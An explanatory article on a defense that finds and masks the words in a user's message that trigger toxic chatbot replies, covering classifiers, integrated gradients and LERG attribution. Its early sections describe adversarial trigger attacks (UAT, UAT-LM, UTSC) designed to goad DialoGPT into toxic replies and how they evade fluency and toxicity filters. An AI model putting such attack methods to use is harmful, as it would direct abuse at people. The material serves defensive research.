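# Finding and masking the words that trigger toxic chatbot replies

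## What is a toxicity trigger, and what must a defense against it do?

A toxicity trigger is a word or phrase in a user's message that makes a chatbot much more likely to give a toxic reply, meaning one that is rude, hateful or demeaning toward a person or group. Some attackers use triggers deliberately to make the chatbot insult somebody, but other users include them unintentionally. Developers have mostly dealt with toxic replies by retraining the chatbot or blocking the reply. A less common defense is to look for the words in the user's message that caused the toxic reply, mask them and let the chatbot answer again. *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers* (Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and detailed example, built for Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT.

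### Chatbots trained on Reddit

DialoGPT and its Facebook counterpart BlenderBot are open-domain chatbots, which means that they converse on any subject and have no set task such as booking a table. Both read and write text in tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and DialoGPT has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Given the conversation so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, a decoding procedure picks one, and the cycle repeats with that token added to the text until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

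p(reply | history) = p(x₁ | history) × p(x₂ | history, x₁) × p(x₃ | history, x₁, x₂) × …

The history, including the user's latest message, appears in every factor, so one word in that message can change the probability of every token that follows. A trigger can work through this effect alone.

The probabilities come from the training data, which for these chatbots was mostly Reddit. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, trained their model on 147 million exchanges from 2005 to 2017. They dropped replies that matched a large blocklist of offensive phrases and left out many forums with a bad reputation. Even so, they withheld the code that turns the model's probabilities into text because of "occasional toxic outputs". Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, trained BlenderBot first on 1.5 billion Reddit examples, then on smaller sets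 of conversations between crowdworkers who had instructions not to use toxic language.

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) gave several models 2,000 Reddit conversations to continue and ran a toxicity classifier on the replies. The classifier flagged 16.5% of the replies written by humans, 21.4% of DialoGPT's (the paper's running text gives 19.9%) and 10.0% of those from the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot. On polite crowdworker chat, the rates fell to 4.4% for DialoGPT and 1.8% for BlenderBot. Toxicity therefore depends on both the training data and the conversation, and the blocklist did not bring DialoGPT below the human rate on Reddit.

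*Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021) helps to explain why. Crowdworkers labeled 2,000 Reddit threads, each extended with replies from DialoGPT and from GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger language model. Human commenters agreed with 42% of the offensive comments they answered but with only 13% of the safe ones, perhaps because people who dislike an offensive comment tend to scroll past it. DialoGPT showed the same pattern and was almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. The workers judged 179 of its 2,000 replies offensive, and only 3.35% of those, about six replies, contained a word from a list of profanities and slurs. So the blocklist worked against offensive vocabulary, but a reply can agree with an insult without using any bad words.

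According to Roller and colleagues, cleaner training data would not fully prevent toxic replies either, because generative models tend to copy from their input, and an unsafe message can still provoke an unsafe answer. This gives some reason to intervene on the message itself.

A chatbot can give toxic replies even when no one is attacking it. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) sent a small BlenderBot a million posts from the politics board of 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, and scored both sides of each exchange. A non-toxic post drew a toxic reply in 5.21% of the exchanges, and a toxic post did in 3.17%. But there were far more non-toxic posts, and only about 7% of them got a toxic reply, compared with 11% of the toxic posts, so toxic wording still raised the risk. "Non-toxic" here means anything below the classifier's cutoff, and many of these posts concerned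 race, gender or politics. With posts from four ordinary Reddit forums, non-toxic messages that drew toxic replies made up less than 1% of exchanges, which is rare for one user but would still happen regularly on a chatbot with many users.

### Triggers that attackers build

Mehrabi and colleagues tested their defense mainly against triggers that a program had generated to provoke DialoGPT. These triggers fall into three families, which differ in how much they look like something a person would write.

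The oldest family of triggers dates to *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019), which defined universal triggers as "input-agnostic sequences of tokens", strings that push a model toward a chosen kind of output whatever text follows them. An automated search selects these strings only for their effect on the output, so they are usually gibberish. Mehrabi and colleagues call this attack UAT, for universal adversarial trigger.

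UAT-LM adds a fluency term to the search, which improves a string's score when a language model assigns its tokens high probability. This makes the trigger less strange but doesn't make it fit the conversation, because the fluency term doesn't depend on what the speakers have said.

The last family is UTSC (unigram trigger with selection criteria). A dialogue model starts from a single trigger word and generates whole messages that continue the conversation, and the attacker keeps one based on its toxicity score. UTSC-1 keeps the most toxic message, UTSC-2 the least toxic message that a classifier would still label toxic, and UTSC-3 the least toxic of all.

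Perplexity puts a number on the difference in fluency. It measures how badly a language model predicts a text, and for a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) ),

or one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens as they came. A perplexity of 39 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had been choosing among 39 equally likely tokens. Figures from models with different vocabularies are not comparable, but Mehrabi and colleagues took all of theirs from one model, GPT-2, on which DialoGPT is built.

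| Text | Average GPT-2 perplexity | Multiple of unattacked conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UAT triggers | about 10,000,000 | about 250,000 |
| UAT-LM triggers | about 10,000 | about 250 |
| UTSC-1 messages | about 160 | about 4 |
| DialoGPT conversation without an attack | about 39 | 1 |

A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,257 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,257. The UAT strings have a perplexity roughly 200 times as high.

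Suppose a chatbot operator refuses every message with a perplexity above 1,000. Judging by the averages, this filter would stop UAT by a very wide margin, and UAT-LM too, but it would let UTSC-1 through. To catch UTSC-1, the operator would have to lower the threshold to about 100, and people's real messages, with their slang, typing errors and unusual names, will sometimes exceed that. It is hard to say how often, because Mehrabi and colleagues reported averages without the spread around them and did not run such a filter. Even so, a fourfold difference between averages is a poor basis for a filter.

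The paper calls the UTSC messages "imperceptible", which is accurate for their fluency but not always for their toxicity. On a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the cutoff for "toxic", the UTSC-1 messages averaged 0.61, so a toxicity check on the user's side would probably catch most of them. UTSC-3 messages averaged 0.10 and never rose above 0.45, so they would pass both fluency and toxicity filters, but they were also the weakest attack. DialoGPT's replies to them averaged 0.11, compared with 0.21 after UTSC-1. Even the strong attacks usually failed, since human judges found a toxic reply in only about 20% of the attacked conversations.

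### Deciding what counts as toxic

All of these figures depend on a classifier, and the tests of the defense repeatedly use three classifiers. Anyone can download Toxic-bert, a model from the developer Unitary, and examine its internals, which matters for a defense that must identify why the classifier flagged a reply. Perspective API is a Google web service that returns a score between 0 and 1. The third, usually called the Safety classifier, comes from ParlAI, Facebook's toolkit for dialogue research. Xu and colleagues trained their standard version on about 150,000 Wikipedia comments labeled for personal attacks, a set of dialogue remarks that included 8,000 offensive examples, and 16,000 examples that crowdworkers had written to fool an earlier classifier.

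Mehrabi and colleagues rank Toxic-bert as the least sensitive of the three classifiers, followed by Perspective API and then the Safety classifier, and they judge Perspective API closest to human judgment. They base the ranking on comparing the classifiers' performance and reading examples, and they give no separate accuracy figures for it. A reply that passes Toxic-bert can still fail the other two, so a claim that a defense removed some percentage of toxic replies means little unless the classifier is named.

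Perspective API, one of these toxicity measures, will close after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) draw a lesson from the closure for the whole field's measurement infrastructure. Once the public service closes, researchers studying triggers will no longer be able to use it to repeat the Perspective measurements on new replies.

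### Changing the subject

The simplest defense runs a toxicity classifier on each draft reply before the user sees it, and intervenes only when the classifier flags one. Xu and colleagues also run the classifier on the user's messages. When it flags something, the chatbot discards the draft and sends a non sequitur, a canned change of subject. Theirs begins "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" and then proposes a topic drawn at random from a list of 1,087 that they considered safe. The canned reply becomes part of the conversation history, and the chatbot continues from there.

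This prevents toxicity very effectively, because a stock sentence about a harmless topic is very unlikely to offend. The remaining risk is that the gate fails to fire. Mehrabi and colleagues describe detection as "rather straightforward", but the Safety classifier's F1 score for unsafe text was 85.0 on Wikipedia comments and only 61.0 on conversations in which people had tried to goad a chatbot into bad behavior. The F1 score combines the share of toxic messages caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Training on such conversations raised the score of a larger version of the classifier to 80.8. Xu and colleagues warn against grading a gated chatbot with the classifier that serves as its gate, because the chatbot will then appear perfect whatever the classifier lets through.

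Changing the subject also makes the conversation worse. If a user asks about religion and the chatbot offers to discuss paddleboarding, the question goes unanswered. This may not matter much when the gate rarely fires, and Xu and colleagues found that people rated a gated BlenderBot about as engaging as an ungated one. It matters more for a chatbot such as DialoGPT on Reddit material. If a classifier flags about a fifth of its replies, the chatbot changes the subject about once every five turns, and some of those changes will be false alarms. An attacker can also trigger the topic change at will. Baheti and colleagues object to the related practice of going silent when the user's message looks offensive. They argue that toxicity classifiers raise too many false alarms for that, and that for some applications it would be enough if the chatbot did not agree with the offensive statement.

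Mehrabi and colleagues therefore set the chatbot a harder task, which is to produce a reply that is not toxic and still responds to what the user wrote. They keep the gate, but when it flags a reply, they mask the words in the user's message that led to that reply and have the chatbot generate another one instead of giving the canned sentence.

Finding the words that trigger a toxic reply requires attribution, which scores each input token by how much it contributed to a given output. The output can be a classifier's label marking the reply as toxic, or a particular token in the reply.

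The approach assumes that a few identifiable tokens cause a toxic reply. Mehrabi and colleagues concede that it may fail in subtler cases, where no clear token makes a sentence toxic. Such cases may not be rare, since few of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained an explicit slur or swearword. An attribution method can still give a high score to an ordinary word, and masking that word may change the reply, but the defense then depends much more on the scores being right.

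## How does the defense trace a toxic reply to words in the user's message?

The defense works backward from the chatbot's draft reply. It looks for the words in the reply that made the classifier call it toxic, which Mehrabi and colleagues call L1 tokens. Then it looks for the words in the user's message that made the chatbot produce the L1 tokens, and these are the L2 tokens. The whole procedure is a loop:

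1. The chatbot drafts a reply to the conversation so far. The user doesn't see it yet.
2. The gate (the toxicity classifier) scores the reply. If the score is below the classifier's threshold, the chatbot sends the reply and the procedure ends.
3. If the gate flags the reply, an attribution method scores each token in the reply by how much it contributed to the "toxic" label. The tokens with the highest scores are the L1 tokens.
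4. Another attribution method, LERG (Local Explanation of Response Generation), scores each token in the user's message by how much it raised the probability of the L1 tokens. The tokens with the highest scores are the L2 tokens.
5. The defense masks the L2 tokens in the user's message.
6. The chatbot drafts a new reply to the masked message.
7. The gate scores the new draft. If the draft passes, the chatbot sends it in place of the old one. If it fails, the procedure goes back to step 3 with the new draft and masks more of the message.

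Mehrabi and colleagues don't give a minimum score for selecting a token. The simplest reading is that each pass picks the single highest-scoring one, since they sometimes write "the L1 token", though elsewhere "tokens", and one mask was usually enough in their tests. A failed draft sends the procedure back to step 3, so each pass analyzes the newest reply, and a different toxic word there can lead to a different word in the user's message.

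The defense screens the chatbot's draft with Toxic-bert. *Detoxify* (Hanu, 2020) describes it as a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments, with separate labels for toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting and identity-based hateful text. Mehrabi and colleagues explained its decisions with *Transformers Interpret*, an open-source tool that gives each word a positive score if it pushed the classifier toward a label and a negative score if it pushed the classifier away. The tool's documentation gives the example of a sentiment classifier applied to "I love you, I like you". For the label "positive", "love" scores 0.78, "like" 0.19 and the comma −0.02. The defense scores the words in the chatbot's draft in the same way, using the label "toxic".

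*Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation* (Tuan, Pryor and colleagues, 2021) introduced LERG, which repeatedly removes some of the words from a message and records how the chatbot's probability for each token of a fixed reply changes. LERG then gives a score to every pair of message token and reply token. Tuan and colleagues mostly wanted to explain replies written by people, because a reply sampled from the model contains the model's own errors. The defense instead applies LERG to the chatbot's draft reply. This is possible because LERG only needs a reply whose probability the chatbot can compute.

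### An invented example

The conversation and all the numbers in this example are made up, and each word counts as one token. A user writes:

> My brother burned the toast again.

The chatbot drafts "Your brother is an idiot." The gate gives this draft a toxicity score of 0.94, well above a threshold of 0.5, so the chatbot doesn't send it. The tool then explains the gate's decision:

| Token in the draft reply | Contribution to the "toxic" label |
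| --- | --- |
| Your | 0.12 |
| brother | 0.07 |
| is | 0.05 |
| an | 0.10 |
| **idiot** | **0.83** |
| . | −0.02 |

The L1 token is "idiot". The message has seven tokens and the reply has six, counting full stops, so LERG produces 42 scores. The defense needs only the seven scores for "idiot", which are in the middle column below. For comparison, the right-hand column shows each message token's total score across the whole reply.

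| Token in the user's message | Score for "idiot" | Total for the whole reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| My | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| brother | 0.55 | 3.10 |
| **burned** | **1.40** | 1.75 |
| the | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| toast | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| again | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| . | 0.01 | 0.05 |

In one version of LERG, a score is an average change in the logarithm of a probability. On that reading, 1.40 means that the word "burned" made "idiot" about four times as likely, since e^1.40 ≈ 4.06. So "burned" is the L2 token, and the defense masks it:

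> My brother ____ the toast again.

The chatbot now drafts "I love toast in the morning. Does he make it for you?" The gate scores this at 0.02, and the user receives it.

The new reply is polite and, unlike a canned change of subject, still about the brother and the toast. But it doesn't address the user's complaint, because the word that expressed it was masked.

Suppose instead that the new draft had been "He sounds useless", with a score of 0.71. The procedure would repeat with that draft. "Useless" would be the L1 token, LERG would score the six words and punctuation marks that remain in the message, and "again" might score highest. The chatbot would then make its third attempt from "My brother ____ the toast ____."

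### Why one layer isn't enough

In this defense, toxic-bert's only input is the chatbot's reply, y, so we can write the toxicity score as T(y). An attribution method divides T(y) among the tokens of y, so it can identify "idiot" in the reply but never "burned" in the user's message, x. The message affects the reply through the chatbot's probabilities, p(y | x), so finding the L2 tokens requires a method that examines the chatbot.

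Running the classifier on the user's message and masking whatever it flags as toxic would be simpler, but this would work only when the user's wording is itself abusive. It would mask nothing in the burned toast example, because no word there is toxic, and it would miss the mildly worded UTSC-3 attacks.

The defense needs the explanation of the classifier because the L1 tokens identify which part of the reply LERG should explain. Without them, LERG would score each word in the message by its contribution to the whole reply, as in the right-hand column of the table. "Brother" has the highest total there, mostly because it made the chatbot write "brother" back, which is harmless. Masking "brother" would remove the topic of the conversation and leave in place the word that contributed most to the insult.

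A cruder approach, without attribution, is to remove each word of the message in turn, have the chatbot draft a reply each time, and keep the version that the gate scores lowest. But chatbots often choose their tokens partly at random, so two drafts can differ even when the message is the same, and the lowest score might be luck. LERG avoids this source of noise by comparing probabilities for one fixed reply.

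The noise also affects step 6. If decoding is random, the chatbot may write something harmless on its second try even without a mask, so a clean second draft is weak evidence that the masked word caused the toxic one. To measure the mask's effect, one would have to compare masked redrafts with redrafts from the original message.

Toxic-bert and DialoGPT also split text into tokens differently, which complicates passing the L1 tokens from one method to the other. A rare insult might be two tokens in one model and three in the other, so an implementation has to find the same stretch of text among the chatbot's tokens for the reply and combine their scores. Combining scores probably does little harm, since Tuan and colleagues found that LERG performed much the same when they averaged its token scores over whole phrases.

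### What "masking" means for a model that reads left to right

Masking a word for toxic-bert means replacing it with a special mask token from the model's vocabulary. The token appeared many times in training, because developers train this family of models by hiding words in a text and having the model predict them from the text on both sides.

DialoGPT, by contrast, predicts each token only from the tokens before it. It wasn't trained on text with hidden words, and its standard vocabulary has no mask token. So the instruction to mask "burned" leaves at least three possibilities for what the chatbot receives.

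**Deleting the word** gives the chatbot "My brother the toast again." This removes the word completely, but the result can be ungrammatical or mean something else. If the masked word is "not", deleting it reverses the sentence's meaning.

One option is to replace the word with a placeholder, such as a row of underscores. The underscores show that something is missing, but DialoGPT processes them like any other text. People on Reddit use underscores for blanks, quizzes and censored swearwords, so the placeholder could suggest a swearword to a chatbot that has just insulted someone.

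The operator can leave "burned" in place but block every later token from attending to it. Attention is how a model of this kind uses earlier tokens when it processes a later one. The block has to cover the rest of the user's message as well as the reply. If it covered only the reply, "toast" and "again" would still carry information about "burned", because the model used "burned" when it processed them.

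Mehrabi and colleagues write that the defender "masks the L2 tokens" but never define the operation, so it's unclear from the paper which of these they used. Anyone who wants to rebuild the defense exactly would need to check their Python code, which is public on GitHub in a repository called Robust-Agents.

The sources for LERG don't resolve the matter either. In their formulas, Tuan and colleagues treat an altered message as the original with some words removed, which resembles deletion. But in their user study, they showed people messages with blanks, so that "What would the roses cost me?" became "__ roses cost __". Human judges used these messages to choose between possible replies, and the study doesn't show what DialoGPT would do with underscores.

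Even for models that have a mask token, researchers use "mask" in several senses. Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Dual Masking for Robust Adversarial Defense*, sort earlier defenses by whether they replace a word with the mask token, replace it and then predict a new word for the gap, or insert extra mask tokens. Their own defense fine-tunes the model on text with inserted mask tokens to prepare it for them before an attack. Mehrabi and colleagues describe no comparable training for DialoGPT.

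The choice matters because a score of 1.40 for "burned" estimates what happens to "idiot" when "burned" is removed the way LERG removed it. If LERG deleted words to get its scores and the defense instead replaces them with underscores, the scores predict the effect of a different change. It makes sense to use the same operation for both, which is easy because the published *LERG* software lets the user supply the function that alters the message.

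The algorithm also covers only one reply, so an operator has to decide which version of the message to keep in the conversation history. If the original stays, "burned" can influence the chatbot's next reply too, and the gate may have to intervene again. Keeping the masked version permanently removes the word from the chatbot's context, so a user who later asks "So what should he do about it?" may get a confused answer.

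### What the defender needs

The two layers need different kinds of access. *Transformers Interpret* needs the classifier itself and its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Packt's *Exploring the Transformers Interpret toolbox* describes the tool as gradient-based. A gradient measures how quickly an output changes as each input changes, and computing one requires the model's internal weights. Toxic-bert's weights are available, but Perspective API returns only scores, so *Transformers Interpret* can't be used with it.

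LERG needs less access to the chatbot because it doesn't use gradients or weights. It needs the probability that the chatbot gives to each token of a reply that the defender supplies, for many altered versions of the message. An interface that returns only text isn't enough, and neither is one that reports probabilities only for the chatbot's own output, because an altered message will usually lead to a different reply.

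A company that runs its own chatbot has all of this and can also hold back a draft while the procedure runs. A company that rents a model may have only the text of the replies. For models that are closed or hard to interpret, Mehrabi and colleagues suggest using explanations from a proxy, a different model that the defender can examine. They concede that this may make the defense less effective.

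Their evidence for using a proxy classifier is stronger than their evidence for using a proxy chatbot. They explained replies with Toxic-bert, then checked the results with Perspective API and the Safety classifier, which also measured less toxicity. A defender who prefers to detect toxic replies with Perspective API could therefore still use Toxic-bert to find the L1 tokens. Sometimes Toxic-bert will not label a reply toxic when Perspective API does. The defender then has to request the scores behind the "toxic" label explicitly, which *Transformers Interpret* allows.

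If the chatbot is a closed model, an open model such as DialoGPT could serve as a proxy and compute the probability of the closed model's reply. The paper's experiments didn't test this. It would work only if the same words push both models toward the same insult, and there's no particular reason to expect that of two chatbots with different training data. If "burned" triggers the insult in one model and "again" triggers it in the other, the defense will mask the wrong word.

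### What the loop guarantees

If the operator follows the algorithm, the user never receives a reply that the gate flags, even if both attribution methods are useless. Bad attribution scores lead the defense to mask the wrong words, which damages the message and requires extra passes, but the gate still checks every draft and alone determines whether it is acceptable.

The guarantee therefore depends on how reliable the gate is. The loop also stops at the first draft that passes, however narrowly. With a threshold of 0.5, the defense sends a reply that scores 0.49, even if one more mask would have lowered the score to 0.05.

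Toxic-bert flags some harmless replies and misses some offensive ones. According to Hanu, it will probably flag any comment that contains swearing or insults, whatever the author's tone or intention, including jokes and self-mockery. The gate may therefore flag a harmless reply such as "Damn, that sounds delicious", and the defense would then mask part of a harmless message. The classifier also scores the reply without the conversation around it. If a user asks "Isn't my brother an idiot?" and the chatbot answers "Yes, he really is", the gate will probably let the answer through because nothing in it is offensive by itself, and neither layer of the defense will run. This gap is serious because DialoGPT tends to agree with offensive comments.

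The gate can flag different replies depending on where the defender got the classifier. Mehrabi and colleagues took Toxic-bert from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. According to the model's page there, the hosted versions give different results from Hanu's own software library. If someone repeats the experiment with the library, the loop may start on different replies.

Masking a few tokens may not be enough to prevent a toxic reply. If every round masks at least one new token, a message of M tokens allows at most M rounds. After that, the chatbot has only the earlier conversation to go on, and its reply could still be toxic. Mehrabi and colleagues say to repeat the procedure until a draft passes, but don't say what to do if none does. An operator would need to add a fallback, such as a canned change of subject.

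This could happen when the cause of the toxic reply lies outside the latest message. The defense uses LERG to look for L2 tokens only in the message that the chatbot is answering. That suits the paper's experiments, in which the attacker sends one hostile message and the defense acts on the next reply. But the chatbot's probabilities depend on the whole conversation history. If a user spends several turns describing the brother as lazy and stupid and then asks "So what do you think of him?", the last message has almost nothing worth masking. The defense could remove every word of it and still leave in place the descriptions that led to the insult.

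## How is each word's responsibility scored, and how reliable are the scores?

The defense uses gradients inside Toxic-bert to score the L1 tokens in the chatbot's reply, and LERG to score the L2 tokens in the user's message. Both methods have a sound mathematical basis, but a correct score can still be a poor guide to which word to mask.

### Scoring the reply with integrated gradients

According to its documentation, *Transformers Interpret* uses integrated gradients and a variant that applies the same calculation at a chosen layer of the network. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients because ordinary gradients can be close to zero even for words that caused the label. For example, if a reply contains two insults, its toxicity score may already be so near the maximum that a slight change to either insult barely affects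 it, which makes both gradients close to zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the output is 1 and the gradient is 0, so a score based on the gradient attributes none of the rise to x.

Integrated gradients instead adds up the gradients along a straight path from a blank input, called the baseline, to the real input. For a model F, an input x and a baseline x′, the score of the i-th input number is

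IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

where α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The integral is therefore 0.5, and x scores 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output.

This is a case of a general property called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

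If Toxic-bert gave the blank input a toxicity score of 0.01 and a reply 0.94, the scores of the reply's words would add up to 0.93. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at points along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to get within 5% of the integral, and they recommend checking that the scores add up to roughly the expected total.

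For text, the input numbers come from the tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. A token's score is the sum of the scores of the numbers in its embedding. Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models* describes this use of the embedding layer for sentiment classifiers. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend setting every embedding to zero as the baseline. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector is a reasonable stand-in for no information, even though no real sentence has all-zero embeddings. Some software instead uses the embedding of a padding token or an unknown-word token, which can change the scores.

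The scores that *Transformers Interpret* reports don't seem to have the completeness property. In the documentation's example, "I love you, I like you", the scores for the label "positive" add up to about 2.08, although a probability can't rise by more than 1. Their squares add up to 1.00, so the tool evidently rescales each set of scores to a fixed length. Rescaling doesn't change which word scores highest, so the defense still picks the same L1 token. But a defender can't use the scores' size to judge how toxic the words are, because the scores for a mildly rude reply are rescaled to the same length as those for a vicious one. Some word will also score highest even when the classifier is reacting to the sentence as a whole.

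The highest-scoring word is sometimes not the one a person would choose. The documentation also shows an emotion classifier applied to a comment that calls a film "frightening and gross in parts" and says the writer's parents hated it. For the label "disgust", "hated" scores 0.51, "gross" only 0.24, and "frightening" −0.81. The classifier may really give little weight to "gross", or the attribution may be misleading, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Sundararajan and colleagues ran into this problem with every empirical test they could think of, so they justified integrated gradients by listing properties that any attribution method should have and showing that theirs has them.

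Mehrabi and colleagues do not report whether their L1 tokens match the words that people find toxic. One could check this with a comparison like Toxic Spans Detection, a task in the SemEval-2021 research competition in which systems had to mark the parts of a comment that made it toxic. Good agreement would be reassuring, but the defense depends on finding the word that changed Toxic-bert's score, which may not be the word that offends a person.

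### Scoring the user's message with LERG

Tuan and colleagues derived the main version of LERG, called LERG_S, from the Shapley value. This is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players according to how much each contributed. Here the players are the M tokens of the user's message, and the payoff v(S) is what the model outputs when it sees only a subset S of them. The Shapley value of token xᵢ is

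φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {xᵢ}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every subset S that doesn't contain xᵢ, and |S| is the number of tokens in S.

The second bracket is the difference that xᵢ makes when it joins the tokens in S, and the first bracket weights that difference. If the tokens of a blank message are restored one at a time in random order, each to its original position, the weight is the probability that exactly the tokens in S are already there when xᵢ is restored. These probabilities add up to 1 across all possible sets S, so the Shapley value is a weighted average of the differences that xᵢ makes.

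LERG_S applies this to one reply token at a time and uses the logarithm of its probability as the payoff:

v(S) = log p(yⱼ | S, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

Here yⱼ is the reply token under examination, such as "idiot", and y₁ … yⱼ₋₁ are the reply tokens before it. Substituting this into the second bracket gives the LERG_S score:

Φᵢⱼ = average over S of [ log p(yⱼ | S ∪ {xᵢ}, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) − log p(yⱼ | S, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) ]

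With logarithms, a rise in a reply token's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as a rise from 0.05 to 0.5. Tuan and colleagues wanted this because reply tokens that are very probable anyway would otherwise get the largest scores.

The scores for one reply token add up to the difference between its log-probability with the full message and with no message. In the burned toast example, the seven scores for "idiot" add up to 3.13. Since e^3.13 ≈ 23, the full message made "idiot" about 23 times as likely as it would have been with no message.

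A message of M tokens has 2ᴹ subsets, which is over a million for twenty tokens, so Tuan and colleagues used 1,000 random samples. For very short messages, a chatbot operator could use every subset instead of sampling, since nine tokens have only 512.

LERG_L, the other version, resembles LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a popular method that approximates a complicated model with a simple linear one near a single input. LERG_L removes random tokens from the message and records the ratio

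r = p(yⱼ | altered message) / p(yⱼ | original message).

It then chooses one score per message token to minimize the total squared difference between r and the sum of the scores of the tokens still present. LIME does the same with the probability itself instead of the ratio. Mehrabi and colleagues don't say which version of LERG they used.

### When two words are responsible

Suppose a user calls his brother "lazy" and "useless", and the chatbot replies with "idiot". For simplicity, suppose no other word in the message matters. The table gives made-up log-probabilities for "idiot" in two situations, with the probabilities in brackets.

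| Words left in the message | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | −6 (0.0025) | −6 (0.0025) |
| Only "lazy" | −2 (0.135) | −6 (0.0025) |
| Only "useless" | −2 (0.135) | −6 (0.0025) |
| Both | −1.8 (0.165) | −1.8 (0.165) |

With two words, "lazy" goes in first half the time and second half the time. If either word is enough, its LERG_S score is

½ × [−2 − (−6)] + ½ × [−1.8 − (−2)] = ½ × 4 + ½ × 0.2 = 2.1

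and "useless" gets the same score by symmetry. The two scores add up to 4.2, exactly the difference between −1.8 and −6, so the attribution is correct. Yet masking one of the words only lowers the probability of "idiot" from 0.165 to 0.135. Masking both lowers it to 0.0025.

If both words are needed, each word's score is ½ × 0 + ½ × 4.2, which is again 2.1, but masking either one lowers the probability to 0.0025. The scores are the same whether masking one word does almost nothing or solves the problem.

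LERG_L also has trouble when either word is enough. The ratio r is then 1 with both words present and 0.82 with one. If the four versions of the message are weighted equally, the best linear fit gives each word a score of about 0.61. This implies that masking one word would halve the probability of "idiot", but the probability falls by only 18%.

The defense runs in a loop, so it can mask more words if the first mask wasn't enough. If the chatbot writes "idiot" again after the defense has masked "lazy", LERG scores the remaining message. The word "useless" now gets −2 − (−6) = 4, so the defense masks it on the second pass.

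This happens only if the gate flags the second draft. With random decoding, the chatbot would avoid "idiot" at that point in the reply 86.5% of the time with one mask and 83.5% with no mask, so the mask would contribute little to a clean second draft.

Mehrabi and colleagues found that one mask was enough for every attack except UAT-LM, where about 10% of cases needed two or three. This suggests that redundant triggers were uncommon in their attacks, although some second drafts may have succeeded by luck.

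The defender can catch the problem before asking for a new draft by running the chatbot once to compute the probability of "idiot" in the old reply, given the masked message. If the probability has hardly changed, the defender should mask another word before asking for the draft. The algorithm that Mehrabi and colleagues describe does not include this check.

LERG_S is better than leave-one-out scoring at finding all the words that contributed to a toxic reply, though the defender can't tell from its scores how many of them to mask. Leave-one-out scores each word by what happens when that word alone is missing, so it predicts the effect of a single mask exactly. But when either "lazy" or "useless" is enough to trigger a toxic reply, it gives them only 0.2 each, so an unimportant word could outrank them both.

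This advantage could be weaker in Tuan and colleagues' experiments, because they changed at most half of the input tokens in each sample to avoid very unnatural messages. In a two-word message, this rule would never remove both words, so LERG_S would measure only the step from −2 to −1.8 and give each word 0.2 instead of 2.1. The problem would be smaller in longer messages, because some samples could leave out both triggers.

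Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can divide credit differently between inputs that act together. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with baselines of 0 and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with the value 1, while the Shapley value splits it equally. They call preferring either answer "somewhat subjective" and say their method doesn't address interactions between inputs. So if a reply contains two insults, the L1 scores don't show whether one of them would have been enough for the toxic label.

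### Tests of LERG

Tuan and colleagues tested LERG on DailyDialog, a collection of conversations about everyday topics. They fine-tuned two chatbots on it, a GPT model and DialoGPT, which reached perplexities of 12.35 and 11.83 on the test conversations. They then compared LERG with several other ways of scoring the words in a message.

In the removal test, they deleted the highest-scoring tokens from each message and measured how much worse the chatbot predicted the reply. The result is a ratio:

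perplexity of the reply after the deletion / perplexity of the reply with the full message

A ratio of 1.20 means perplexity rose by 20%. A good scoring method should produce a large rise with few deletions. In the user study, the messages with blanks kept only the top 20% of tokens, and people had to pick the right reply out of four. The removal figures in the table come from the *LERG* software page.

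| Scoring method | Ratio after deleting 10% of tokens | Ratio after deleting 50% | Correct choices in the user study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 1.07 | 1.44 | 36.15% |
| Attention | 1.03 | 1.48 | 34.75% |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.63 | 42.52% |
| LIME | 1.13 | 1.82 | 46.37% |
| LERG_L | 1.14 | 1.86 | 47.97% |
| LERG_S | 1.20 | 2.21 | 56.03% |

LERG_S did best throughout, and also in a sufficiency test, which keeps only the highest-scoring tokens. With a suitable share of the message left, both chatbots predicted the reply better than with the whole message, apparently because some of the deleted words had made the reply less likely.

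Much of this success comes from the Shapley value rather than LERG's changes to it. A simplified Shapley method that used ordinary probabilities reached 53.65% in the user study, 2.4 percentage points below LERG_S. Tuan and colleagues call the difference significant, but with 600 answers per method, that gap could easily be chance. The 13.5-point lead over gradient scores is much more convincing.

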